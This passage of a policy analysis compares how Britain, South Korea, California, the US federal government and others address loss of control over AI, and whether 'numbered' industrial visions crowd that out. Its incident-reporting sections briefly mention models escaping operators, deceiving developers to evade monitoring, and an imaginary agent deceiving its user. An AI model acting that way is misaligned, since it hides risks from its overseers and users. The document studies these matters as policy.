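Ichikawa, writing for CSIS, found that only 2.5 per cent of the sentences in Japan's AI Strategy 2022 are about AI governance. The share was about ten times as high in British and American texts, and higher still in the EU's. Because the strategy's stated purpose included realising Society 5.0, the figure looks like evidence that the vision drew attention away from risk.

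| Government | Text | Share of sentences about governance |
|---|---|---|
| EU | White Paper on AI, February 2020 | 65% |
| United States | AI.gov, a government website, as of December 2022 | 26% |
| Britain | National AI Strategy, September 2021 | 24% |
| Japan | AI Strategy 2022, April 2022 | 2.5% |

The count is hard to check because Ichikawa describes the method only as "author's analysis" and does not explain which sentences counted as governance. The four texts also had different purposes. The Commission wrote its White Paper largely to consult on regulation, so its high share is unsurprising, and AI.gov is not a strategy document. The fairest comparison is between the British and Japanese strategies, but Japan's economy ministry had issued separate guidelines on AI governance three months earlier, so the strategy's drafters had less need to cover the subject. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues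 (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn that comparing only each government's best-known document can hide strengths and gaps, and propose comparing its whole portfolio of laws, strategies, guidance and budgets.

The shares do not correspond to whether a country has a numbered vision either. British officials were still using a numbered label in 2021 and the United States had none, yet the two countries' shares differ by only two points. The EU published its White Paper eleven months before the Industry 5.0 brief.

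Ichikawa's count also gives a sentence about biased recruitment software the same weight as one about a system that nobody can switch off. In the British strategy, ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with general human abilities whose aims differ from people's. In a strategy of 400 sentences, that statement would raise the share of sentences about governance by a quarter of a percentage point. The count measures how much officials wrote about governance in one document, but not whether they gave anyone the job of keeping AI under control.

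### Britain

Britain had a numbered vision before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In the white paper *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), ministers promised to put Britain "at the crest of this global wave of technological innovation". They worried mainly that regulators would fall behind, and cited a survey in which 92 per cent of businesses expected to suffer if regulators did not adapt within two to three years.

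The proposed remedy resembled Japan's agile governance. Laws would set outcomes and let companies choose how to achieve them, and officials would pilot an "innovation test" to check how new laws affected innovation. A Regulatory Horizons Council would advise on the reforms needed for the "rapid and safe introduction" of new technology. For AI, ministers had set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation because they believed that a lack of good governance risked "losing confidence amongst the public and holding businesses back". They were treating risk partly as a matter of public acceptance, as the crowding-out view predicts.

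British policy addressed loss of control over AI while officials were still using the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" label. In July 2021 the UK government used the label again in *Standards for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a plan for technical standards. Two months later it published the AI strategy with the statement on non-aligned AI. In November 2023 Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park and announced an institute to test frontier models, whose work includes loss of control. This interest probably arose partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had studied catastrophic risks from AI for years.

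Britain's preference for flexible regulation outlasted the label. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, existing regulators apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, within their current powers. By August 2026 Britain still had no comprehensive AI statute. In January 2025 the government accepted all 50 recommendations of a plan to expand the use of AI. A month later it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on serious security risks. This approach to legislation matches the 2019 white paper, but ministers who already preferred light regulation could have chosen both the approach and the label.

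### South Korea

South Korea set up a presidential committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2017 and closed it in 2022. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. They may be the first set by a country, but similar duties had already applied in the EU since August 2025 and in California for three weeks.

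CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law, gives its purposes as protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness. AI counts as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as drinking water, nuclear plants, loans or student assessment. Article 32 separately covers very large models. It applies only to AI that meets three conditions:

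- Its developers used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained on 20 trillion fragments of text would need about 830 billion parameters to reach it (6 × 8.3 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶). Companies whose AI meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science minister.

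In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on how to apply these duties. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, responded with *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). As quoted in that response, the draft defines a safety incident as a case in which a risk "is actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises, because of a malfunction or similar cause. This would cover an AI system that escaped its operator and injured someone, but probably not one that hid a fault and hurt nobody. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it.

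BSA wants the ministry to limit reports to specified severe harms and to apply Article 32 to models, not to the systems built on them. It argues that the law's threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is a feature of the model. But as Stix and colleagues stress, control also depends on an agent's tools and permissions, which belong to the system. BSA also reasonably asks the ministry to divide the duties between developers and the companies that adapt their models, because those companies cannot inspect the original training.

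Loss of control does not appear in the conditions in Article 32 or in the draft definitions. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* describes the ministry's January 2026 guidelines as covering "reasonably foreseeable risks" across the life of an AI system, a phrase broad enough to include loss of control. Korea's clearest commitment is the mandate of its AI safety institute, which includes loss of control. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the institute opened in November 2024, before parliament passed the law.

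The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, describes the law as combining industrial promotion with baseline obligations, and the government is allowing at least a year before it imposes fines. Legislators are already trying to change the law. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labelling rules"), counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies define in advance what an AI agent may do, which bears more directly on control than anything in the draft notice.

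South Korea's national ambition also lasted longer than its numbered vision. The government's AI action plan of February 2026 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan covers twelve areas of work, including models, defence and culture, and puts regulation under the heading "AI regulatory innovation". The council behind the plan also has a strategic motive. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, warned that the United States could again restrict exports of frontier models, as it had with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, according to Nam (2026) in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. In November the council decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to Kim (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* ("AI legislation: amending existing laws first").

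South Korea's safety duties came after the committee had closed, which partly fits the crowding-out view. But they also came after the release of ChatGPT, the Bletchley summit, and a second summit that South Korea co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024. In Japan, the label faded and no comparable duties followed.

### Indonesia and Thailand

Indonesia launched Making Indonesia 4.0 in 2018 to modernise industries such as food, textiles and cars. Thailand 4.0 dates from 2016 and is numbered differently, with an innovation-based economy as the fourth stage after farming, light industry and heavy industry. Neither country has a company that trains frontier models.

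Indonesia nevertheless endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns about control of AI, and is among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. The advisers gave only technical feedback, so their participation doesn't commit any government to a policy. Thailand did not attend the Bletchley summit. Both countries have a 4.0 programme, but Indonesia took a larger part in the discussion, perhaps because only Indonesia belongs to the G20.

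These cases are a weak test of the effect of numbered visions. A country with no frontier developers has little reason to write rules for training frontier models, whatever it calls its industrial policy. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that governments publish in different languages and in different detail, and that an unsuccessful search does not always mean a provision is missing. It is therefore safer to leave open whether Indonesian and Thai rules cover loss of control than to report that they do not.

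### California and the US federal government

The US federal government had no numbered vision, and its policy on loss of control over AI changed within two years. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order's definition of these models included the ability to evade human control through deception. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

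Prabhakar and colleagues describe its replacement, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which contains more than 90 actions and emphasises innovation, infrastructure and American leadership. One action is research on "AI control systems", which could produce useful safeguards but places no duty on developers. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in August 2026. The export control on Mythos 5 shows that Washington was willing to restrict a frontier model, but export controls limit who can obtain a model and do not ensure that its users can stop it.

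California took the opposite course. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". BSA summarises four kinds, two of which concern control:

- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

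Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule on deception is unusual because companies must report it even if nobody has been hurt. It could give officials an early warning that they probably wouldn't get under the EU's definition or the Korean draft. It would still not cover the imaginary factory's scheduling agent, which deceived its user rather than its developer.

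Such duties are spreading. New York has begun registering companies before its own AI safety law takes effect in 2027, and Australia plans legislation on risk assessment and incident reporting, according to Kim's later article, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* ("Frontier AI enters the regulatory framework").

Neither California nor the US federal government has a numbered vision. They regulate many of the same companies and can consult the same researchers, but their AI policies differ, probably in large part because of party politics. Federal AI policy also changed between 2024 and 2025, and the change of president explains that better than any account of coming stages of society.

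### The cases in a two-by-two table

The table counts a case as having an explicit provision on loss of control if a law or its official explanation names the problem, or if a public body's mandate or programme of work includes it. This rule is generous, but it excludes voluntary advice to companies, such as the point about controllability in Japan's guidelines for business.

| | Explicit provision on loss of control | No explicit provision |
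|---|---|---|
| **Numbered vision, current or former** | EU, Britain, South Korea | Japan |
| **No numbered vision** | California; US federal government, October 2023 to January 2025 | US federal government since January 2025 |

A numbered vision does not prevent a government from addressing loss of control, and a government can also neglect the problem without one. This rules out the strictest version of the crowding-out view, but a vision might still cause a government to do less than it otherwise would. For example, South Korea might have named loss of control in Article 32 if it had never had a committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, but a table cannot show whether it would have.

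Six governments are too few to establish a pattern. Counting the federal government only as it stands now, three of the four governments with a numbered vision have a provision, compared with one of the two without. If four of the six were chosen at random to have a provision, at least three of those chosen would have a vision 60 per cent of the time (nine of fifteen possible combinations). Even a perfect match, with all four having a vision, would occur one time in fifteen.

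The result also depends on the definition, so someone who wanted to defend or attack these visions could choose one that gave the desired answer. If only a binding legal duty that names loss of control counts, California qualifies. Britain and Japan do not, and neither does South Korea, at least under its conditions and draft definitions. It is doubtful whether the EU qualifies, since its law names the problem only in a recital and the code that spells it out is voluntary. Under this definition, one of the two governments without a numbered vision qualifies, compared with one of the four that have one if the EU counts, and none if it does not.

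Timing is also a difficulty, because Britain and South Korea made their main commitments on loss of control after their governments had stopped, or nearly stopped, relying on the label. If only visions in official use at the time count, the EU and Japan remain, with one case on each side. The British statement of September 2021 is the best evidence that a government can actively use the label and also be concerned about misalignment, but it is one sentence in a long strategy.

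These governments also learned from one another, so the table contains fewer than six independent cases. The EU copied a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration into the AI Act. California and South Korea adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after it appeared in Biden's order. Ichikawa reports for CSIS that Japan's governing party proposed reporting duties for advanced AI in February 2024 partly to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws. Some provisions may therefore reflect other governments' actions more than each government's own view of the risk.

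Whether a government has explicit provisions may depend more on the presence of frontier AI developers and safety researchers than on a numbered vision. California and Britain have both groups, and each has explicit provisions. But the US federal government, which has the same developers and researchers as California, dropped its provision, and France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules because they wanted to protect their national AI companies. A strong industry gives a government something to regulate, but it also gives companies influence over the rules. Researchers can warn officials about a danger but cannot make them act on it.

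A better test would compare countries that have similar industries and alliances but differ in whether they have a numbered vision. Singapore, a rich, technologically advanced country without a leading frontier AI developer, is a useful but imperfect counterpart to Japan. Its "Smart Nation" programme had no number until October 2024, when the government relaunched it as Smart Nation 2.0, and the number refers to a second version of the programme, not a stage of society. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Singapore relies on sectoral law and non-binding AI frameworks, including a general one from 2020 and one for AI agents from January 2026. Japan also uses voluntary guidelines that cover agents. Singapore's example suggests that Japan could have adopted soft law without a numbered vision, though Singapore too had an official vision of a digital future.
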